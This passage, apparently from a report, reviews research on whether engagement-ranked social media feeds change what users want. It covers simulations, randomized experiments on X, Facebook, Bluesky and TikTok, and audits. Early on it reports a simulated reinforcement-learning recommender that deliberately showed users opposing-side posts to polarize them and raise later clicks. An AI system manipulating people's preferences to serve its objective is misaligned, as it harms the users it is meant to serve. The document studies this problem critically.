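Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a system an explicit ability to plan by training it with reinforcement learning to maximize total clicks over many recommendations. It recommended 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source.

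Kasirzadeh and Evans represented each simulated user as three click probabilities, one for each source. The "strong left" user, for example, started at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. They added one rule based on research into polarization: when users with a political leaning see posts from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

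The system learned to do this on purpose, in the limited sense that it gave up clicks to do it. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session with left-wing users finding out which way they leaned, then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists posts that roughly matched their initial preferences, because it had no way to polarize them. It used the same strategy when tested on simulated users it had not been trained on.

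A simplified calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. If the system shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts and the user's click rate stays at 0.4, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that the system first shows ten right-wing posts, which the user clicks at a rate of 0.1, and that these are enough to raise the click rate on the remaining 20 left-wing posts to 0.75. The expected total is then 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks.

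Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder method, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It scored about as well as the learning algorithm. This concerns them because the algorithm kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a less harmful one was available. That is a fair reading, but the result also suggests that tampering had only a small advantage, even in a simulation with only three sources and a rule that made tampering possible. A real system has to learn from much noisier data and might never find so small an advantage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side and polarized some users by chance.

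The definition of user tampering may be more useful than the simulation. A system exploits user tampering if it would sometimes make different recommendations had it learned in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. In the two-step example, provocative content would earn only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 clicks in such a world, so the planning system would choose broad content instead, which means it is tampering. The short-sighted system is not tampering, because it picks provocative content for its 0.6 click rate and would do so in either world.

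### Estimating the change before release

If companies could predict how a new recommender would change people, they could reject or adjust it before release. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposes a way to make such predictions from records that platforms already have.

The method first trains a model on what people saw and chose in the past to predict how their preferences tend to change. It then simulates how the same people's preferences would change under the new recommender and compares the result with changes that the designers consider reasonably safe. If the predicted preferences are far from the safe ones, the designers investigate or retrain the recommender with a penalty.

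Carroll and colleagues tried two rough standards of safety: the user's original preferences, and the preferences the user would develop with a random feed, which they call "natural" shifts. They scored each recommender on ordinary engagement and on how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had followed each safe path. The table gives the scores. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

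| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences in one area, where their choices were easier to predict. Under their original preferences, users would have found its selections to have slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift.

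The researchers describe the penalty's effect on engagement as slight, but a company might disagree. The penalty lowered engagement under the long-term recommender by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was about 8% below engagement under the ordinary short-sighted recommender. A company already profiting from long-term training would therefore lose much more engagement by adopting the penalty than one that had never used such training.

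The unpenalized long-term recommender scored a total of 8.91 when evaluated with the learned model of users, compared with 6.33 when evaluated with their true preferences. It still ranked below the penalized version, so an auditor could probably use such a model to choose between designs but should be wary of relying on the exact scores.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say this may not be true of real settings. They also had to assume they knew how people with given preferences choose between items. In their view, nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

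### When clicks misstate what people want

A feed can serve people badly without changing them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self carries on to the next without considering whether to stop. The thoughtful self wants to continue with probability q after each item, and once it has had enough it gets no more value. Each item before then is worth v on average, and the time an item takes would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the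 averages for one session are:

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The second part of each formula covers the time the user stays after the thoughtful self wants to stop. This extra time makes the session longer and the user worse off. The following table uses invented values, with v = 1.2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | Items until the user has had enough | Session length | Net benefit |
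|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| More interesting | 0 | 12 | 12 | 2.4 |
| More compulsive | 2/3 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 10 items to 12. A company that looked only at session length would consider them equally successful, although one made users better off and the other reduced their net benefit to zero. If the company made the feed any more compulsive, the net benefit would become negative and users would quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform can vary only p, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

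They don't conclude that compulsive content is always bad, since it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. The user's net benefit then peaks at 3 when p = 0.5, so some increase in engagement helps. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.84, where the net benefit is zero again.

Two of the model's assumptions favor platforms. The first is that the company wants to make users happy and fails only because it mistakes clicks for preferences. The second is that people correctly predict how a visit will turn out on average, so anyone who would be worse off using the app stays away. But people who overestimate their self-control could keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off.

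This is a misspecified objective without preference shaping. It needs much weaker assumptions than Russell's claim, because nobody's tastes have to change and the system doesn't have to plan. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) provides some support, describing a study in which X's feed treated outrage as interest. The remedy is also different, because a penalty on preference shifts wouldn't help the guest with the chips, who needs a host with better information about what guests want, such as their answers to survey questions.

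### Which changes are legitimate?

To distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence, a regulator or designer needs a baseline for how a person's preferences would or should have developed without the recommender system.

Users' original preferences are a simple baseline for judging preference shaping, but against that baseline every new interest counts as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A system that kept serving that person's old tastes would be a bad recommender. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They prefer removing the incentive, because good arguments and evidence also change what people want.

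A random feed allows for some change in users' preferences, but it isn't neutral, because it depends on what people upload, and they upload what the existing ranking favors. Carroll and colleagues use it as a stand-in for an unobservable ideal in which a user could consider all the available content and choose freely. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it depends on whom the user already follows, and the platform may have suggested many of those accounts.

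Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that if a person will want different things in 2035 than in 2022, it isn't obvious whether a machine should serve the earlier preferences, the later ones, or some average of the two. He also points out that babies are born without most of the preferences adults have, and that culture and propaganda have always shaped what people want.

People have preferences about their own preferences, so one way to judge whether a change in them is legitimate is to ask whether the person approves of it. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. The man whose woodworking feed filled up with street arguments might enjoy them and still not want to be someone who enjoys them.

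It is hard to decide when to ask people about a change in their preferences. The teenager in the earlier example, whose feed gave him a taste for gambling videos, might have objected at 16 if someone had described the change to him. At 19, he might say he is glad of it, but his approval could itself be a product of the feed. Asking only beforehand would rule out changes that people later welcome. Many people who are glad they grew fond of opera would have refused in advance. Even without a complete theory, regulators can start with changes that people object to beforehand and also regret afterwards, since these are hard to defend on any baseline.

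The definitions of manipulation differ mainly in whether they focus on the system or the person. Kasirzadeh and Evans define it by why the system recommends what it does. Their definition includes a system that plans to interest a user in gardening because gardeners return more often, but excludes a short-sighted feed that makes someone more extreme by accident, however great the harm. Carroll and colleagues look at where the person's preferences end up. Their measure could flag both cases, because any large departure from the baseline counts as suspect until someone investigates.

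Neither approach would be easy to use in enforcement. An authority applying Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition would have to retrain a platform's system in an artificial world where posts don't change people. Carroll and colleagues' measure requires a reliable model of how users' preferences develop, which only the platform has the data to build.

### How far ahead deployed systems plan

In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell said that social media algorithms choose what will work best in the long term "just because of the way the algorithm is constructed". X's published ranking formula doesn't work this way. It uses predicted reactions to the post itself, which is only the first step in the two-step example, and doesn't estimate how the post will change the user's behavior next month.

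Other companies train recommenders for long-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been short-sighted but that this approach was a growing trend, with notable work from YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning, though one of the systems they cite decided which notifications to send rather than how to rank a feed.

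Pinterest's 2026 work on rewarding its recommender for users' new interests is closer to what Russell describes. But a user who takes up pottery after seeing it on Pinterest may have discovered something she would always have liked, or her preferences may have changed. The gains in engagement and retention that Pinterest measured could have come from either. They also don't show that the system learned to give up immediate clicks in order to change people, as the simulated system did.

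The public evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Russell's. Some deployed systems have an incentive to shape preferences, and short-sighted ones could do so by accident, but no public evidence shows a deployed feed carrying out a learned plan to change its users.

A short-sighted formula doesn't guarantee that a feed like X's is safe, because companies constantly test different versions of their recommenders on live users. Suppose a company tries 20 sets of ranking weights for three months each and keeps whichever set brings the most people back. Each version optimizes only one step ahead, but the company has selected for effects that took three months to appear, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If one version kept people coming back partly by changing what they wanted, it could win without anyone at the company knowing why. Any such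 effect may be small, because selection among 20 versions is much weaker than an algorithm that learns from billions of clicks. Outsiders couldn't find it by reading the ranking code, because it would depend on which versions the company tested and how it chose between them.

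## What controlled experiments found

Controlled experiments test recommenders on real people, whereas simulations model people who behave as the programmer assumed. Researchers assign participants to different feeds at random, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feeds caused the difference. These experiments give good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see and how long they stay. The evidence that it changes opinions is mixed, and the effects are small. Very few experiments come close to testing for preference shaping.

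Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects consistent with the data.

### What people see

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US Twitter users: the ten that the engagement ranking put first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that the engagement ranking's tweets expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Reading them also made people feel worse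 about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. Everyone rated both sets in one sitting, so the study can't show whether these feelings lasted.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a milder pattern in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. The researchers recorded the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred US users. The algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20% more common in it, and liberal posts 3%. But entertainment accounts' share of posts rose the most, by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for activists.

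X can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. William Brady and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their own algorithms for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 US users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly.

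In the referee reports published with Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), one referee objected that measuring a feed's content was "almost like a manipulation check", because it only confirms that the algorithm does what its designers intended. That seems right for the feed that demoted toxic posts. It is less fair to the engagement feed, which showed more outrage even though the researchers designed it to maximize engagement rather than outrage.

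Results from Facebook and Instagram were partly the opposite. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than users with algorithmic feeds did, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content.

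### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Guess and colleagues (2023) reported that untrustworthy news made up a 40.9% smaller share of news views in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the algorithm in this comparison was not Facebook's normal one. During the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed, intended to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The 2023 paper did not report these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news's share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

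These figures can be used to make a rough correction. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59.1. Undoing a 24% cut gives 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8, which is still 22% below the chronological feed. The correction should arguably be smaller, because the drop began on election day, 3 November, so it covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Facebook's normal algorithm therefore probably showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a much smaller margin than readers of the paper would think. The calculation is approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims about the election could have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

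Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but this caveat doesn't fully answer the objection that the comparison group's feed changed partway through and readers of the paper did not know. The objection matters less for the paper's finding on political attitudes, discussed below, because Gauthier and colleagues got a similar result on X without the company's help.

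Meta's involvement is a broader concern. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) critiques a newer paper, noting that 12 of that paper's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees and that all the measuring instruments were Meta's. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but the project's independent evaluator had described the arrangement as "independence by permission". This doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders have to rely on Meta to tell them what the feed was doing during an experiment, and they lacked that information in 2020.

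### Whether people prefer an engagement feed

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, people only slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 SD, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter's earlier internal tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service than a chronological feed did.

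This is fairly direct but modest evidence of a misspecified objective. Critics who claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want have to account for the overall result, which slightly favors engagement ranking.

The researchers then built a third list for each user by picking the ten tweets that the user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had collected. This list was less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so it might be able to find civil posts by political opponents that users would welcome.

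Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested alternatives at a larger scale. They recruited 9,386 US adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange, remove and add posts. For six months from September 2024, each person had either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five others:

- a ranking that promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
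- the same ranking, but with insults, moral outrage and similar content pushed down
- one that replaced political posts with posts that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- one that replaced political posts with posts a language model expected both parties to value
- one that added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by an average of 0.038 SD across all five rankings. The two largest declines came from adding news (0.068 SD) and challenging stereotypes (0.064 SD). The ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones did not significantly worsen people's experience. In the Bluesky experiment, however, people whose feed demoted toxic posts and constant posters enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed.

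Stray and colleagues also found that time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, as one would expect if those platforms had already tuned their feeds for engagement. On X it rose by about 19 seconds a day. The increase is tiny, but it suggests that X's ranking was not even maximizing time on the site, at least for desktop users. If so, a platform could improve its feed in some respects without losing engagement.

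People seem to enjoy personalization itself. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) studied people's TikTok use during a week with a less personalized feed. Participants opened the app less often, spent less time on it and controlled their use better, but they enjoyed it less. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a change that makes a feed more compulsive can also make it more enjoyable, and personalization may be such a change.

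### Political opinions

Many of these researchers measure affective polarization, which is hostility toward the opposing party. They often ask people to rate the parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. Related experiments in the same collaboration that limited reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources did not affect attitudes either. In the *Nature* commentary *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) interpreted the results as showing the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization. This conclusion is about a remedy and leaves open whether the algorithms had influenced people's opinions in earlier years.

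*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the popular belief that YouTube radicalizes its viewers, using four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on an imitation of the site. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. One version of the recommender usually offered three videos from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side. The other version offered two from each side. The one-sided recommender changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but it had hardly any effect on their opinions. The fourth experiment assigned some people to a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, which also produced no substantial shift in opinion.

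The first video did affect the attitudes of political moderates, so the experiments could detect some persuasion. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. The results are good evidence that a single session of slanted recommendations doesn't radicalize the average viewer. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

Researchers who changed the amount of hostile content in a feed did find an effect on affective polarization. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 X users install a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about 11% of what participants saw. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for seven days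 moved such posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The effects were about equal in size even though the first treatment cut exposure by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. The similarity could be noise, or the first few extra hostile posts may matter more than the rest.

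When Gauthier and colleagues switched people between X's two feeds, they found almost no effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. Milli and colleagues' findings, taken with Piccardi and colleagues', suggest that engagement ranking should increase polarization, because it shows people more hostile posts and those posts make them colder toward their opponents. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that X's two feeds differ by a few percentage points in most kinds of political content, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of the hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which weakens the claim that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts.

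Stray and colleagues found that their five rankings together reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other party. They compare this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarization. The comparison makes the effect sound more durable than they could show, because they measured it while the extension was still running.

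This result warrants some caution. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If none of the rankings worked and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result as strong as the one for polarization would still be 40%. Three such results would be unlikely, though, and the estimates for all five rankings pointed toward less polarization. The researchers found no significant effect on news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence.

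Of these experiments, only Gauthier and colleagues' separately tested the effects of switching an algorithm on and switching it off. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed. Those moved from it to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD on an overall index (interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed.

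Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on participants' opinions. The estimate was 0.017 SD, and its p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. This is fairly precise because most participants had started on the algorithmic feed. If switching the algorithm off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the estimate should have been near −0.12.

| Experiment | Platform and sample | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on opinions |
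|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, consenting US users | Algorithmic to chronological | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube, 8,883 people | More one-sided or more extreme videos | 15 to 30 minutes | Minimal |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 1,256 people | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder toward the other party |
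| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 9,386 people | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Polarization down 0.027 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 1,206 people | Chronological to algorithmic | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 3,759 people | Algorithmic to chronological | 7 weeks | None detected |

### Why the results on opinions differ

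Treatment length does not fully explain why the results differ. The three-month experiment on Facebook found no effect, while the one-week experiment on X found one. Length probably matters most for Liu and colleagues' null result, because half an hour is very little compared with years of use. Philine Widmer, who worked on another experiment on X, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effects were small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, and that people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing, level off or fade.

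A better explanation for several of the null results is that the algorithm had already influenced the participants. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, people started following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the comparison group's did. People moved off the algorithm kept following the same kinds of accounts. So a long-standing user's chronological feed still reflects the algorithm's earlier influence. The same may have been true of Facebook users in 2020.

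This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed were unusual. On average they were older and more educated, and they used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also differ in personality, for example in how much control they want, and might react more strongly when they have to use one.

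The experiments also can't measure effects that spread between users. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, those people's friends, and the politicians and journalists they follow, keep posting for an audience whose feeds are still ranked by engagement. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people who post for attention would probably adjust. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits of their rankings. They may be right, but posters could also learn to imitate whatever a bridging classifier scores highly, as YouTube uploaders learned to make misleading thumbnails.

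The same problem affects measurements of how much harm existing feeds do. If people have learned from engagement ranking to write angrier posts, the chronological feed contains those posts too. Comparing the two feeds would then understate the effect of engagement ranking on the whole platform.

Some experiments are too small to detect realistic effects. One of the Bluesky referees noted that the researchers had planned to detect effects of at least 0.10 SD on attitudes. An earlier experiment on news and polarization, which the referee counted among those with larger effects, had found only 0.03 to 0.06 SD with 17,635 people. A null result from a few hundred people per group therefore doesn't rule out effects as large as most that other researchers have found.

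### Well-being and habit

Fewer experiments have looked at compulsive use, the main issue in the European Commission's case against TikTok, and some of their results are surprising.

Piccardi and colleagues asked people about their emotions while they scrolled. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and about 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. Those who saw more hostile posts were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. Surveys after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions, so the effect on mood was probably short-lived.

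Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that hiding toxic posts and comments made people feel worse. For six weeks, their browser extension hid this content on Facebook, X and Reddit for some of 664 desktop users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD (standard error 0.05), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

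Because any extension that removes posts could be annoying, the researchers hid a similar number of random, non-toxic posts for another group, whose symptoms did not change. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD with the filter, and they think this was because it removed part of what people's friends and political allies were talking about. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from ordinary users than from large accounts. But the result needs replication, particularly because Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample. Most of their rankings left toxic posts in place or only moved them down the feed, which may explain the difference.

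The experiment shows that a regulator can't conclude that an algorithm makes users unhappy just because it shows them more hostile content. It did not test engagement ranking or show that toxic posts are good for people.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compare their result with experiments by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who paid people to stop using Facebook. Four weeks without it before the 2018 US midterm elections raised well-being by 0.09 SD, and a similar experiment in 2020 improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 SD. These experiments estimated the effect of the whole service, including messages, groups and notifications, so they don't show how much of that effect comes from the recommender.

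*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that separated the effects of personalization from those of using the app at all. Researchers paid some participants to switch off personalization for four weeks and others to stop using the app entirely. Afterward, those who had switched off personalization used Douyin significantly less than the control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who had quit went back to using the app about as much as the control group, and, unexpectedly, their mental health was worse. Neither treatment changed opinion polarization.

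These results suggest that personalization contributes to heavy use in a way that a break from the app doesn't fix.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's attempt to reduce habitual late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to get some rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the week of the campaign, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

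According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. During the campaign, these people watched the celebrity videos, and the system learned from this and kept recommending related videos after the boost ended. If this is right, it is a good example of a misspecified objective in a working product. The company wanted the videos to send people to sleep, but the recommender only had a record of what people watched, which couldn't distinguish someone who stopped watching to go to sleep from someone who was bored.

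### Lasting changes in what people want

None of these experiments ran the full test for preference shaping, which is to offer all participants the same choices some time after their different feeds have ended.

The Douyin experiment comes closest to showing a change in taste, because it measured what people did after the payments had stopped. The group that had gone without personalization used Douyin less and came to think less of it. A broken habit explains the fall in use poorly, since people who had stayed off the app completely should have broken the habit at least as thoroughly. But some people in the group without personalization may have left it off, in which case they were rejecting a different feed from the one the control group had. They could also have come to like the app less without losing their taste for the kind of videos it had been recommending.

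Gauthier and colleagues found changes in whom people follow and which policies they consider important. Policy priorities are arguably preferences, since they concern what people want from a government, but the researchers measured them at the end of the seven weeks and did not then return everyone to the same feed. The changes in whom people follow are also weaker evidence of changed preferences than they appear. The algorithm showed people more conservative activists, and some people followed activists they might have followed earlier if they had known about them.

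Luo and colleagues observed the longest-lasting change in behavior after a treatment ended, but they attribute it to the recommender. In their account, users had liked celebrity videos all along, and only the system's estimate of their tastes changed. The experiment can't completely rule out that a week of celebrity videos gave some people a taste for them. Either way, people would watch more celebrity videos for weeks afterwards, so a lasting change in behavior is not enough to establish preference shaping.

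In the remaining experiments, Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to individual tweets, and Liu and colleagues measured opinions shortly after a viewing session. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues found changes in how people felt about political opponents during the treatment or just after it.

A better experiment would probably start with people who are new to a platform, since the algorithm has not yet affected whom they follow. It would need to last for months. At the end, the researchers would have to show everyone the same posts, because personalized feeds would continue to treat the groups differently based on their histories. The experiment would also have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD, like the one on opinions on X, would require about 1,100 people in each of two groups. The same chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would require about 17,400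 in each group, nearly four times as many people in total as Stray and colleagues studied.

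## What audits and internal documents show about working platforms

Much of what the public knows about working feeds comes from observing them, because few outsiders can run experiments that large. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers use automated accounts to record what a platform recommends. They control everything each account does, so they can see how the feed responds. But an account has no moods or tastes, so an audit can't measure how a person changes.

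Other researchers ask people to donate their viewing histories. A history records what a real person saw, but it doesn't separate the effects of that person's choices from the effects of the recommender system. If a woman's feed is full of sad videos, she may have been looking for them.

Internal documents are often the only way for outsiders to learn what a company was trying to achieve and which side effects it knew about. However, the public mostly sees documents that leakers and litigants select, usually to support a case against the company, so reassuring memos are less likely to become public.

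### Accounts that lingered on sad videos

In July 2021, the Wall Street Journal published a test of TikTok that used more than 100 automated accounts. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) reports that watch time was central to what the accounts saw next. TikTok could identify a new user's interests in under two hours, according to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026).

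The human rights organization Amnesty International ran a more controlled test, published in *Driven into the Darkness* on 7 November 2023. Researchers set up 40 TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts, which left 31. Each account scrolled for about an hour a day over ten days and never liked, searched for or followed anything. It signaled interest only by watching a video twice if the description contained a term from a list. Some accounts used 150 terms related to mental health, others used 480 general terms such as "comedy", and others used both lists.

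Mental health videos peaked at 40% to 55% of the feed between the fifth and eighth days for US accounts interested only in that subject, but stayed below 10% for accounts with general interests. Reviewers examined 540 videos by hand, and the share they considered potentially harmful rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth. This broad category included posts in which people described their own anxiety or depression without romanticizing it.

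The accounts with both kinds of interest may be the most informative. Mental health videos made up less than 1% of their feeds in the US. Amnesty attributes this to the general list, which was three times as long and probably matched far more videos. So the feed filled with mental health videos only for accounts that showed no other interest. Most teenagers like several things, but a depressed teenager may watch little besides mental health videos for a while.

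A fourth group of accounts started with the 150 terms and switched halfway through to 64 terms associated with depression and self-harm. In the US, their feeds then became less focused on mental health, because few videos in them matched the narrower list. This is some evidence against the idea that the feed always leads users to more extreme material. But the groups were too small for statistical tests, and the researchers used the same hashtags to steer the accounts and to measure the results.

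Amnesty International repeated the work in France for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). A researcher operated three accounts by hand, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the rest. Within 20 minutes all three feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and within three hours each had included posts expressing suicidal thoughts.

The researchers then took five portions of different lengths from one account's viewing history and copied each to two automated accounts. Sad or depressive videos made up almost 13% of the next recommendations when they were 4.9% of the history, and 16% when they were 7.6%. Amnesty interprets this as the feed multiplying sad content. The comparison may overstate the effect, because the original account had deliberately skipped everything unrelated to mental health, and a feed that responds to skips would recommend more of what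 was left. The feed responded less strongly to self-harm videos.

Amnesty researcher Lisa Dittmer acknowledges in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) that TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its content rules and user controls. The tests are still fairly good evidence of what the feed will show a child who lingers on sad videos. They can't establish how often real children behave that way or what happens to those who do.

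### An audit that found little drift

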